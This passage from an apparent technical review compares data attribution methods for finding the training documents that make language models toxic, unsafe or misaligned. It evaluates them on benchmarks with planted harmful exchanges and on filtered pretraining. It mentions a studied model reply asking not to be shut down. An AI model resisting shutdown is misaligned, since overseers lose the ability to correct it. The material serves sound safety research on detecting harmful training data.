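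Token scores are imprecise. Grosse and colleagues note that the part of the gradient that belongs to one token also depends on the rest of the text, because the model combines information across tokens. A comma can receive a high score if the model gathers information there. When a word matters because the model is learning to predict it, the score appears on the token before it. Grosse and colleagues also found that documents with almost all their influence in a few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query. Ranking by the number of high-scoring tokens, as Coalson and colleagues did, makes such documents less likely to rank high.

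#### The classifier behind the query set

Many query sets depend on a content filter. Coalson and colleagues used Detoxify both to select toxic queries and to measure the toxicity of the retrained models. Paulo and colleagues used the same Qwen judge to weight their queries and to grade their models. Goodfire used GPT-5-mini to choose the prompts for its probe and to score the final results.

Comparing a classifier with an attribution score thus often means comparing two ways of using a classifier. A content filter applies the classifier to every document, while an attribution method uses it only to select examples of the behavior, then uses the model to find the documents responsible. Attribution can work better even with a mediocre classifier, because a short toxic completion is easier to recognize than a subtly harmful web page. But if the classifier misses some form of the behavior, the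 query set will lack examples of it, and researchers may not notice the gap if they grade the retrained model with the same classifier.

### Scores from activations

Kowal and colleagues show that probe scores can be derived by simplifying an influence function step by step, even though probe scores, unlike influence functions, don't use parameter gradients.

Concept Influence starts with a direction v in the activations of one layer, which represents a concept such as "evil". If a(x) is the layer's activations on text x, the dot product v · a(x) measures how strongly the concept is present. Using this dot product as f gives a score that estimates how much a training document increases the concept's presence when the model reads a test prompt. The score needs the same Hessian and document gradients as the ordinary influence function, so it takes about as long to compute.

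The first simplification ignores curvature, leaving b · g. Both b and g can be rewritten in terms of activations. Let P be the matrix that describes how the activations on the test prompt change as the parameters change, and let D be the same matrix for the training document. By the chain rule, b = Pᵀv and g = −Dᵀ∇ₐL(z), where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns and ∇ₐL(z) is the gradient of the document's loss with respect to its activations. The score becomes

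−v · PDᵀ ∇ₐL(z)

The matrix PDᵀ converts a push on the document's activations into a change in the test prompt's activations. The second simplification replaces this matrix with the identity matrix, which leaves −v · ∇ₐL(z). This assumes that pushing the model towards "evil" on a document pushes it equally far on the test prompt. The assumption is less plausible when the two texts differ, which may be why these scores did worse in Kowal and colleagues' experiments when the training data and test questions covered different subjects.

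The third simplification removes the need for a backward pass through the model by replacing the remaining gradient. The term −∇ₐL(z) points from the model's current activations towards ones that would predict the document better. A rough approximation is the activations on the document's reply minus those on the reply the model would have written itself. The dot product of v with this difference is called the projection difference.

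The last simplification, the vector filter, skips the model's own reply and scores the document by v · a(z). This is the fastest version, but a document can get a high score even if the model would have written almost the same reply without training on that document. The vector filter therefore loses much of what distinguishes an attribution score from a classifier.

These approximations are loose enough to change which documents score highest. In Kowal and colleagues' tests, the two gradient-free scores, the vector filter and projection difference, agreed more with each other and with Concept Influence than with the ordinary influence function. Concept Influence and the ordinary influence function both use gradients and curvature, but their correlation was only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. Whether a method targets a concept direction or a set of example replies may matter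 as much as its formula.

Goodfire adapted the approach to preference training, where each document contains two replies. To build its probe, it collected 150 prompts that the model refused before preference training but answered afterwards. For each prompt, it subtracted the activations on the refusal from those on the harmful answer, then averaged the differences. It scored each training pair by subtracting the activations on the rejected reply from those on the accepted one, then taking the cosine similarity with the probe. A pair scores high if the accepted reply complies with a harmful request and low if it refuses. All the activations came from the model before preference training, so the developer can score the pairs without training on them first. However, building this probe required a model that already showed the behavior.

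Representation similarity compares a document's activations directly with those of the query examples, without a probe. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) treats this method and LESS as two versions of the same procedure, which turns documents and queries into vectors and compares them by cosine similarity. The vectors come from activations in representation similarity and from gradients in LESS.

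### How well scores predict the effect of deletion

An influence score is a slope, so it is reliable only for small changes. Adding up scores to predict the effect of deleting a batch of documents assumes that removing some of them doesn't change the effect of the others.

This assumption fails when documents are redundant. Suppose n documents teach the same unwanted behavior, and the model shows it with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ. With five such documents, the probability is 97%, and removing one lowers it by only 3 percentage points. The five individual effects add up to about 16 points, but removing all five documents lowers the probability by 97. The documents that matter most as a group can therefore have low individual scores, and a developer who deletes only the top of the ranking may leave most of them in place.

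*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared the predicted and actual effects of removing many kinds of groups of training examples from real datasets. The predictions were often far off in size but correlated surprisingly well with the actual effects. They are therefore accurate enough to decide which group to delete, but not to forecast how much the behavior will decrease. The paper's theoretical analysis showed that the correlation need not hold in general. The study also predates the use of influence functions on large language models.

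The problem is probably harder in large language models, because many documents contribute to each behavior. Grosse and colleagues plotted the influence of training passages on eight of their queries. A score of 1 would mean that adding a second copy of a passage made the model's reply about 2.7 times as likely. No passage scored that high, and scores above 0.1 were rare. Still, in a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. A developer would have to delete a large batch of passages to have much effect, and the estimates are least reliable for large batches.

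#### Evidence against influence functions

Some researchers doubt that influence functions work on language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful exchanges mixed with benign ones. The resulting model complied with 90% of harmful test requests, compared with 0.5% after training on benign data alone, so the harmful exchanges were clearly responsible. But with 230 benign exchanges in the mix, three influence scores correctly ranked a harmful exchange as the most influential in at most 7% of cases, compared with 8% for random guessing and 98% for representation similarity. For a test request about insider trading, one of the influence scores was highest for an exchange about recycling paper.

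Li and colleagues offer three explanations: the Hessian approximations are inaccurate, fine-tuning may not have reached an optimum, and a change in parameters doesn't necessarily change behavior to match. The third is less convincing when the score already measures how the parameter change affects f. Still, the log-probability of one harmful reply is only a rough measure of how a model will behave.

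Their results don't rule out the newer methods. They tested LiSSA, the DataInf curvature approximation, and the plain gradient dot product, but not EK-FAC. They scored documents against individual replies, without contrasting harmful replies with harmless ones. Their scores, as defined, also don't correct for the size of a document's gradient, so a few benign exchanges with large gradients could have dominated the rankings. However, the 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the original influence functions perform poorly in practice, and presents the repaired version as a response.

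#### Evidence from retraining

Paulo and colleagues tested the scores more directly by sorting their bad-advice documents by influence, dividing them into ten equal groups and training a separate model on each. The most influential tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential tenth produced about 20 points less. The groups in between mostly followed the predicted order. The scores can therefore rank groups of documents correctly, at least in a small dataset where every document teaches something similar.

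Results from ordinary fine-tuning data are less encouraging. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how often models decline to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took the 2.5% of examples that most promoted or discouraged this behavior, and either deleted them or doubled their weight before retraining. The effects were small and inconsistent, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and weren't reliably better than those of making the same change to random examples. Trying other weights didn't help.

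An attribution method can still identify training examples where a change would matter, even if deleting them does little. When Luo and colleagues kept the prompts selected by score but replaced the replies with refusals, the models refused more often. Replacing the original replies with answers to the questions made the models refuse less often. Both changes worked better than rewriting the replies to randomly chosen prompts.

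A likely reason is that deleting 2.5% of a general dataset leaves many other examples that teach the same behavior, while rewriting that 2.5% adds examples that teach the opposite. Paulo and colleagues deleted a fifth of a dataset that consisted entirely of bad advice. Goodfire did reduce a behavior by deleting the ordinary preference pairs that its probe ranked highest, but the best result from that ranking came from removing 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the dataset. For ordinary training data, a high influence score is therefore weak evidence that deleting a small number of documents will work.

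### What scoring costs

The compute needed for scoring depends mainly on whether a method uses gradients. Running a model on one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six, because training also requires a backward pass to compute gradients. Scoring a corpus by gradients therefore takes about as much compute as training on it once. Scoring it by activations takes about a third as much, because it needs only the forward pass. The projection difference takes more, because the model also has to generate a reply to every prompt.

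Jiao and colleagues measured how long it took to score about 10,000 exchanges when searching for unsafe ones. The table gives the hours on one A6000 graphics processor and, for comparison, the time to fine-tune each model on the same data.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.5 | 1.25 | 8 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.5 | 1.25 | 8 |
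| LESS | 1.5 | 2.5 | 9 |
| DataInf | 1 | 10 | not feasible |
| EK-FAC | 4 | 12 | not feasible |
| Fine-tuning the model | about 4 | about 4 | about 24 |

For Llama 3.2 1B, computing EK-FAC scores took three times as long as training the model. Jiao and colleagues could not run EK-FAC on the 8-billion-parameter model because it needed too much memory and computing for their setup, though Grosse and colleagues had applied it to much larger models at Anthropic. Jiao and colleagues ran LESS with only one saved copy of the model, and it would take longer with several, as its designers intended.

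Pretraining data takes much more compute to score because there is so much of it. Coalson and colleagues estimate that scoring a billion tokens with EK-FAC and Llama 3.2 1B takes 145 hours on one H100 chip. Processing documents in batches and using less precise arithmetic made this about 2.5 times faster. Using a 160-million-parameter model in place of the larger one cut the time to 7.5 hours. At 145 hours per billion tokens, scoring Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would take 1,024 H100s about 35 days, compared with the 47 days needed to train its 32-billion-parameter model. At 7.5 hours per billion, it would take less than two days.

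But a small stand-in may not find the documents that influence a much larger model. Coalson and colleagues got good results from stand-ins with up to 7.5 times fewer parameters than the target, whereas the Olmo model has 200 times as many as theirs. Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential text changes with model size. For a reply in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down, the top passages for an 810-million-parameter model, including one about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution, only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For a 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer is reluctant to part from its crew.

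Another way to save computing is to score only some of the documents. Grosse and colleagues sometimes used a keyword search to pick 10,000 candidates for each query, but this can miss passages that are related to the query in meaning but share few words with it. For other queries, they scanned at least 10 million passages and compared each passage's gradient with many queries at once. Jiao and colleagues also tested MATES, which measures the influence of a sample of documents and trains a small model to predict it for the rest. In their data-selection experiment, scoring and training with MATES took 1.13 times as much computing as training on randomly chosen data, compared with 11 times for gradient cosine similarity.

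Activation-based scores save more time when the dataset is small enough to score in full. Kowal and colleagues scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with projection difference and 1,161 seconds with an influence function. The vector filter was about 20 times faster than the influence function, and the real gap is larger because the influence function's time excludes approximating the Hessian.

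Goodfire reports that its probe scored all 378,000 pairs in its preference dataset in about 12 H100-hours, for $30. A version of LESS took 128 H100-hours, or $320, and a GPT-5-mini judge cost $500. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe, which may have been higher than any of them. To find suitable prompts for the probe, Goodfire wrote 8,000 candidates and sampled 100 replies to each from each model, before and after preference training, both with and without a formatting instruction. GPT-5-mini had to score the resulting 3.2 million replies, about four times as many as the preference dataset contains. A gradient score also needs examples of the behavior, but a judge can work from written instructions alone.

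Simple content filters need far less computing than most of these methods. O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter took less than 1% as much computing as training their model. Attribution scores are also harder to reuse for another model. Paulo and colleagues found that the scores worked best for the model that produced them. But attribution is easier to extend to a new behavior. If the developer has stored compressed gradients for every document, only the new query set needs scoring, whereas a judge would have to reread the whole corpus with a new rubric.

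## Finding planted unsafe examples

Nobody knows exactly which documents in a real training set are harmful, so researchers often test selection methods on data they have contaminated themselves. They hide a few harmful documents among thousands of ordinary ones and check how high each method ranks them. Jiao and colleagues built the safety part of their DATE-LM benchmark this way.

They mixed 10,000 conversations from UltraChat, a dataset of harmless chats written by a language model, with harmful exchanges from one of three other datasets: ToxicChat (97 exchanges), which collects real users' conversations with a chatbot, XSTest-response (66) or JailbreakBench (70). Harmful exchanges made up less than 1% of each mixture. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on these mixtures for five passes. The attribution methods then scored every training document against a query set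 of 10 or 30 other harmful exchanges from the same source. The moderation models classified each exchange without a query set.

### Refusals that resemble harmful answers

Jiao and colleagues ran two versions of the test. In the second, they also added 66 to 121 exchanges in which a user makes a harmful request and the assistant refuses. In one exchange, a user asks how to treat women as the Taliban do, and the assistant replies that it can't give guidance on that. Deleting these refusals could make the model less safe.

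The table shows the average AUPRC over the three datasets.

| Method | Model it scores with | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | its own | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | its own | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | its own | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| GradSafe | its own | 0.546 | 0.546 |
| Representation similarity | Pythia 1B | 0.672 | 0.498 |
| LESS | Pythia 1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
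| EK-FAC | Pythia 1B | 0.571 | 0.313 |
| Representation similarity | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| EK-FAC | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| Representation similarity | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |

Without refusals, representation similarity on the largest model gave the best result, well ahead of WildGuard. Adding refusals lowered the results of WildGuard and Llama Guard by less than 0.02 each, and those of every attribution score in the table by at least 0.16. WildGuard has some advantages here because its developers trained it to recognize refusals and also produced XSTest-response, so that dataset's labels follow their own definition of harm.

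GradSafe uses gradients, but Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe it as closer to a moderation classifier in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. It pairs a prompt with a compliant reply, computes the gradient for the Llama 2 parameters that matter most for safety, and compares it with gradients from known unsafe prompts. It doesn't use the model being trained, so a document gets the same score whichever model will learn from it. Its results with and without added refusals are identical to three decimals on all three datasets. This is odd because GradSafe judges only prompts, so it should have ranked the refusals high for answering harmful ones. The result with refusals is therefore doubtful.

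When LESS used Pythia 1B, nearly all of the drop in its average AUPRC came from JailbreakBench, where it fell from 1.000 to 0.484. On ToxicChat it fell from 0.388 to 0.326, and on XSTest-response it barely changed. The JailbreakBench mixture contained 70 harmful exchanges and 100 refusals. A method that ranked all 170 above the ordinary chats, but in random order, would have an expected AUPRC of about 0.43. LESS scored only slightly above that, and EK-FAC slightly below, at 0.373. The scores easily separated conversations about JailbreakBench requests from ordinary chats, but barely separated the requests the assistant had granted from those it had refused.

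The best result in the table is doubtful by the same calculation. On ToxicChat, representation similarity with Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.989 without refusals and 0.602 with them, while ranking all ToxicChat documents first, in random order, would score about 0.61. The method may have been ranking ToxicChat documents highly in general, whether or not they were harmful, which would be easy because real people typed the ToxicChat prompts and a language model wrote UltraChat. On XSTest-response, it did distinguish harmful documents from refusals to some extent, scoring 0.638 where a random order would give 0.37.

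Any planted test has this weakness if the harmful documents come from a different source than the harmless ones. Adding harmless documents from the same source as the harmful ones, as Jiao and colleagues did, is a good way to expose it.

### Why the gradients are similar

Jiao and colleagues attribute the drop to stylistic similarity, saying that attribution scores respond to how a document is written even when its intent differs. This is plausible because every token in the reply contributes to the gradient, and a refusal often repeats the request. Training on either a refusal or a compliant reply therefore teaches the model to write about the same subject in a similar setting. Only a few tokens, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot", clearly push the model towards refusing.

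A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose the gradient of a harmful exchange is t + c, where t comes from the topic and wording and c from complying. A refusal of the same request then has a gradient of roughly t − c. If t and c are at right angles and t is three times as long as c, the cosine similarity between the refusal and a harmful query on the same topic is

(9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8

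An unrelated chat about cooking has neither component and scores about 0, so the refusal ranks far above almost the whole dataset. Harmful exchanges don't all share one topic, so many of them will score below 1, and some will rank below the refusals.

One remedy is to score each document against harmful answers and subtract its score against refusals of the same requests. With dot products, this is equivalent to using (t + c) − (t − c) = 2c as the query. The topic cancels, so harmful exchanges get positive scores, refusals get negative ones and the cooking chat stays near 0. According to *Follow the Gradient*, He, Xia and Henderson used a score of this kind in 2024, computed from only the first ten tokens of each reply. Those tokens are often enough to distinguish an answer from a refusal, and they leave out most of the shared subject matter. Coalson and colleagues similarly subtract harmless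 completions, but a harmless completion on another subject wouldn't cancel the topic.

Jiao and colleagues didn't include a contrast with refusals in their benchmark, so their results show how standard scores perform with one-sided queries and are weaker evidence against gradient-based scores in general.

### Queries from the model's own replies

The query examples in these tests came from the same datasets as the planted documents. A developer investigating a deployed model may have only the model's own bad replies. When Jiao and colleagues used Pythia 1B's own replies that a judge had rated fully unsafe as queries, LESS stopped working on JailbreakBench.

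The failure extended beyond LESS and that dataset. On XSTest-response, all five gradient-based methods scored 0.006, about what a random ranking would give. On JailbreakBench, the five scores ranged from 0.002 to 0.007. On ToxicChat, the score for LESS fell from 0.388 to 0.097, still about ten times the value for a random ranking.

Pan and colleagues found the same problem earlier and attributed it to neutral tokens, such as function words and bland phrases. Individual harmful tokens have stronger gradients, but the neutral ones outnumber them and dominate the summed gradient. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, also consider parameter gradients too noisy, so they trace harmful output using activations and their gradients instead.

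But neutral tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the datasets' own harmful replies are full of them too, and those replies worked well as queries. Another likely cause is that the model wrote the replies itself. For any prompt, let p(r) be the probability that the model gives reply r. These probabilities always add up to 1, so

Σ p(r) ∇log p(r) = ∇ Σ p(r) = 0

The gradients of a model's own replies therefore cancel out on average. They point in a useful direction only if the researcher selects some replies over others, and selecting the fully unsafe ones does little when most replies are fully unsafe. Pythia 1B's answers were fully unsafe 74% of the time on XSTest, 39% on JailbreakBench and 9% on ToxicChat, the only dataset where the scores kept some signal. This would also explain why Paulo and colleagues' queries worked, since those queries contrasted their model's good and bad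 answers. It doesn't explain why some JailbreakBench scores were below chance.

### Starting from what a classifier finds

Pan and colleagues avoided the problem by taking their queries from the training data. Their method, DABUF, first screens the whole dataset with Llama Guard 3, which flagged fewer than 200 candidates in each of their tests. People then check the candidates and discard the false alarms. The remaining documents become the query set for a gradient score that closely follows LESS, and the developer deletes the training documents that score highest.

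Pan and colleagues tested DABUF on 41,573 UltraChat conversations mixed with either 97 harmful exchanges from ToxicChat or 65 from XSTest-response, about 0.2% of the data. Both mixtures also contained more than 120 refusals. They report that DABUF improved AUPRC on jailbreak data like this by up to 7.5% over the best existing detectors, which included WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and GradSafe.

That result seems to conflict with DATE-LM, where WildGuard did much better than LESS once the data contained refusals. The queries may explain the difference. DATE-LM's queries came from outside the training set, whereas DABUF's are training documents that, as Pan and colleagues define the method, remain in the set to be ranked. These documents resemble a query set that includes them, so part of DABUF's measured success may come from finding documents that people had already confirmed as harmful. DABUF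 also benefits from human checking, which the classifiers in the comparison didn't get.

For gender bias, the reported gain was much larger, up to 44.1%. The model's outputs were short, so Pan and colleagues used them directly as queries, without Llama Guard or human checks. The large gain is plausible because moderation classifiers look for fixed categories of harm, and a document that assumes a nurse must be a woman may not fit any of them. The result is evidence that attribution helps with behaviors that no classifier was built for. The gain would be less impressive if the baseline were a language-model judge with a rubric for gender bias.

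The revised version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Its new method, Denoised Representation Attribution (DRA), deals with neutral tokens more directly by reducing their effect in both the query examples and the training documents before comparing the two. DRA applies to hidden states as well as gradients, so it can also improve representation similarity. The abstract no longer mentions the gains of 7.5% and 44.1%, so those figures describe DABUF, not DRA. According to the new abstract, denoising significantly improves attribution methods on both jailbreak data and gender bias, and the result outperforms the best existing detectors, most of which use moderation classifiers.

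Removing neutral tokens may not solve the refusal problem. In the example above, a refusal resembles a harmful answer because they share a topic, and words about the topic aren't neutral like "the". A method would also have to discount the request's topic.

In planted tests, attribution has no general advantage over classifiers or judges, though it doesn't always do worse. When Rosser and Lee mixed misaligned data into benign data, a language-model judge performed best and a probe came second.

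### Retraining after deletion

For each method, Jiao and colleagues deleted its top 30 documents, retrained the models, and had GPT-4o grade their answers to harmful questions from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of answers graded 5, for every combination of model and dataset. "All data" means the model was trained on the full mixture, and "benign only" means it was trained without the harmful exchanges.

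| Model and dataset | All data | Benign only | WildGuard | GradSafe | Representation similarity | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, ToxicChat | 9.3% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 8.7% | 5.3% |
| Pythia 1B, XSTest | 74.0% | 62.0% | 80.0% | 64.0% | 60.0% | 58.0% |
| Pythia 1B, JailbreakBench | 38.7% | 33.3% | 48.0% | 44.7% | 45.3% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ToxicChat | 17.3% | 11.3% | 17.3% | 14.0% | 12.7% | 10.0% |
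| Llama 3.2 1B, XSTest | 68.0% | 52.0% | 66.0% | 62.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, JailbreakBench | 52.7% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 48.0% | 54.0% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ToxicChat | 40.7% | 32.0% | 27.3% | 30.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | 86.0% | 62.0% | 86.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 56.0% | 58.7% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 55.3% |

In the most striking row, Llama 3.1 8B on XSTest, WildGuard was much better than LESS at finding the harmful exchanges, with an AUPRC of 0.930 against 0.615. Yet deleting the 30 documents WildGuard ranked highest left attack success at 86%, while deleting LESS's top 30 lowered it to 72%. A model trained only on the benign data scored 62%, so deleting LESS's top 30 apparently removed more than half of the increase caused by the harmful documents, even though there were more than twice as many harmful documents as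 deletions.

Other rows are harder to believe. For Pythia 1B and JailbreakBench, all four filtered models complied more often than the unfiltered one. LESS ranked the harmful exchanges perfectly there, so all 30 documents it deleted were harmful, yet attack success rose from 38.7% to 42.0%. In four of the nine rows, the LESS-filtered model looks safer than the benign-only model, even though more than half of the harmful exchanges were still in its training data. Deletion could have this effect by removing harmless-looking chats that also weaken safety. But for Llama 3.1 8B and ToxicChat, all four methods gave a lower attack success rate than benign data alone, and all four are unlikely to have found such chats.

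Sampling error is a simpler explanation. Jiao and colleagues don't state how many test prompts they used, but they averaged their results over five runs. Every XSTest rate is a multiple of 2%, and all the others are multiples of two-thirds of a percentage point. This fits 10 prompts for XSTest and 30 for each of the other datasets.

On XSTest, the difference between 86% and 72% is probably the difference between 43 and 36 fully unsafe answers out of 50. The standard error of a rate p based on n independent answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the five answers to each prompt were independent of one another, n would be 50 and the standard error of the difference would be about 8 percentage points. If the model always answered a prompt the same way, n would in effect be 10 and the standard error would be about 18 points. The actual standard error is probably between these two values, although it could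 be smaller because both models answered the same prompts. In either case, the 14-point difference is less than two standard errors, so it isn't convincing by the usual standard.

For the datasets with 30 prompts, the same calculation gives an error of about 6 to 13 points when rates are near 45%. The full set of harmful JailbreakBench exchanges raised attack success by only 4 to 5 points in any model, so the test is too small to measure how much of that effect a filter removed. These error estimates also leave out variation between training runs, because the five runs repeated only the answering.

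LESS produced the lowest attack success of the four filters in all nine rows of the table. If the methods were equally good and the rows independent, the chance of that would be about 1 in 260,000. The rows aren't independent, since the three models share prompts and training data, but coincidence is still an unlikely explanation. Averaged over the nine rows, attack success was 49.6% with all the data, 48.9% after filtering with WildGuard, between 46% and 48% with GradSafe and representation similarity, and 40.7% with LESS. The average grades showed the same pattern less strongly, at 3.56 with all the data, 3.54 with WildGuard and 3.34 with LESS.

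The test sets appear to contain 30, 10 and 30 prompts, the same sizes as the query sets. If Jiao and colleagues tested the models on the same prompts they used as queries, LESS selected training documents related to the test prompts themselves, while WildGuard did not use those prompts. That could explain some of LESS's lead over WildGuard, but less of its lead over representation similarity, which used the same queries. The table therefore supports the claim that LESS chose more useful deletions than WildGuard in this setting, but it doesn't establish how much more useful they were or whether the improvement extends to other harmful requests.

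All these models were trained on mixtures without refusals, where attribution scores detect harmful documents best. Adding refusals lowered LESS's AUPRC for Llama 3.1 8B on JailbreakBench from 0.767 to 0.114. Ranking all 100 refusals first, then all 70 harmful exchanges, then the ordinary chats would have given about 0.24, so many ordinary chats must also have outranked harmful exchanges. The top 30 documents in LESS's ranking would probably include few harmful ones, and deleting the refusals among them might make the model comply with harmful requests more often.

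Pan and colleagues' retraining experiments are closer to practice in this respect, because their jailbreak mixtures contained refusals. They report that models were safer when retrained after DABUF's deletions than after deletions by existing detectors. Their test sets were also small, with 30 prompts for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest-response, so a single XSTest-response prompt accounts for 5 percentage points.

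## Pretraining from scratch on filtered text

The toxic passages in a pretraining corpus, unlike the planted exchanges in those tests, are unlabelled and scattered through millions of pages from which the model also learns grammar, facts and storytelling. To test the effect of deleting them, researchers have to filter the corpus and train a model from random weights.

Coalson and colleagues tested both kinds of selection by training Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 1B, from scratch with four passes over the same billion tokens of OpenWebText. Some versions learned from the unaltered text and some from text cleaned by a content filter. Others used the researchers' own method, IF-Guide, which selects text by influence score but penalizes it during training instead of deleting it.

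### How the experiments measure toxicity

The test prompts came from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, and half of them were toxic. Coalson and colleagues sampled 25 completions per prompt, as in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), and limited each to 20 tokens. The classifier Detoxify scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1.

Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 completions scores 0.5 or more.

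Both measures depend on the worst of 25 completions, so they can be high for a model that is rarely toxic. If each completion had a 3% chance of being toxic, the model's toxicity probability would be 1 − 0.97²⁵, or 53%. To halve that figure, the 3% would have to fall to about 1.2%. The unfiltered Pythia 160M had a toxicity probability of 56% and an EMT of 0.557.

### Deleting whole documents

Coalson and colleagues first tried deleting documents. They ranked every training document by its average EK-FAC influence on a set of toxic completions, removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, and retrained Pythia 160M from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but worsened perplexity and accuracy, as described earlier.

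Content filters worked better on the same model. The word list, which C4's builders also used, lowered EMT by 26%, from 0.557 to 0.413. A filter that removed every document Detoxify scored above 0.25 lowered it by 39%, to 0.339. Perplexity improved slightly with both filters, from 25.84 to 25.63. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model guesses the last word of a passage, fell from 45.0% to 43.3% with the word list and 44.0% with Detoxify.

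The classifier reduced toxicity more than deleting half the corpus by influence did, with almost no loss of fluency. The fluency comparison is unfair, though, because Coalson and colleagues replaced the filtered documents with clean text. They describe no such replacement after deletion by influence. If they made none, that model had only half as much text to learn from.

The methods may also have removed different amounts of text. Coalson and colleagues give each filter's rule but not how much text it removed. The word list could have removed a large share, because the training documents were blocks of 2,048 tokens and a single listed word was enough to remove a block. Coalson and colleagues also report no random-removal baseline. Even so, the weak results at 10% suggest that ranking whole web documents by a standard influence score is a poor way to find the ones that make a model toxic.

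A developer can also reduce toxicity after pretraining instead of filtering the corpus. Training the unfiltered Pythia 160M on preference pairs with DPO gave an EMT of 0.348, about the same as filtering with Detoxify. Reward-augmented decoding, in which a second model steers the choice of each token away from toxic text, gave an EMT of 0.118 but slows every reply.

### Penalizing tokens instead of deleting them

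IF-Guide differs from plain deletion in two ways. It selects individual tokens and their neighbors, up to 2% of the corpus, using the token-level scores described earlier. It then trains the model to make those tokens less likely. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, the loss is

−Σ log p (over ordinary tokens) + λ Σ log p (over selected tokens)

When λ is 1, training lowers the probability of a selected token as strongly as it would otherwise have raised it. When λ is 0, the model still uses selected tokens as context for later ones but isn't trained to predict them.

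With λ at 1, the EMT of Pythia 160M fell to 0.101. The table gives the results for Pythia 1B. The second toxicity column uses a different classifier, trained to recognize implicit toxicity such as stereotypes and veiled insults.

| Training text | EMT, Detoxify | EMT, implicit toxicity | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.585 | 0.548 | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Word list | 0.458 | 0.450 | 18.48 | 49.8% |
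| Detoxify filter | 0.375 | 0.404 | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 0.245 | 22.22 | 46.4% |

Detoxify both filtered the text and scored the resulting models, which probably makes the Detoxify filter look better than it is. The filter reduced toxicity by 36% according to Detoxify, but by only 26% according to the other classifier. IF-Guide also used Detoxify, to select the toxic completions that served as queries. Its reduction fell from 80% to 55% under the other classifier, which is still more than twice the filter's reduction.

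IF-Guide's lead also holds on prompts from other sources. On AttaQ, a set of questions meant to provoke unsafe answers, Pythia 1B's EMT was 0.486 without filtering, 0.301 with the Detoxify filter and 0.130 with IF-Guide. The main test could not show this because its prompts came from the same benchmark as the influence queries, though the examples were different.

#### How much of the gain comes from the penalty

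IF-Guide deletes nothing, so these results don't measure how well deletion by attribution works. The closest evidence is a test in the appendix with the penalty turned off (λ = 0), in which Pythia 410M skipped the selected tokens. Its EMT was 0.30, compared with 0.571 without filtering and 0.356 with the Detoxify filter, and its perplexity was the same as the unfiltered model's. Turning on the penalty lowered EMT to 0.14. About three-fifths of IF-Guide's total reduction therefore came from no longer learning the selected tokens, and the rest came from the penalty.

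Skipping at most 2% of the tokens thus worked better than removing whole documents with a classifier. But the difference is modest, and Coalson and colleagues tuned IF-Guide's settings while testing the Detoxify filter at only one threshold. Some of those settings had large effects. EMT was 0.44 when they penalized the high-scoring tokens alone and 0.48 when they also penalized two neighbors on each side, both worse than the 0.30 they got with one neighbor on each side and no penalty. With λ above 1, training broke down and the models tended to repeat the same tokens endlessly.

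#### Penalties guided by a classifier

Coalson and colleagues don't report testing a penalty on tokens flagged by a classifier, so their results can't separate the value of influence scores from the value of the penalty. An earlier experiment comes close to this comparison. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter model on 3.3 billion tokens and scored every sentence with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier. In one version they discarded the documents with the worst average scores, and in another they kept those documents but penalized the model for predicting sentences that scored badly.

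Discarding documents reduced toxicity in unprompted samples more than the penalty did. But when the researchers used another language model to search for prompts that provoke toxic replies, such replies were much harder to get from the penalized model than from the others. The penalized model was also less capable than the filtered one. It averaged 68.8 after fine-tuning on eight language-understanding tasks, compared with 71.0 for the filtered model and 72.1 for the ordinary one, and its LAMBADA accuracy was very low.

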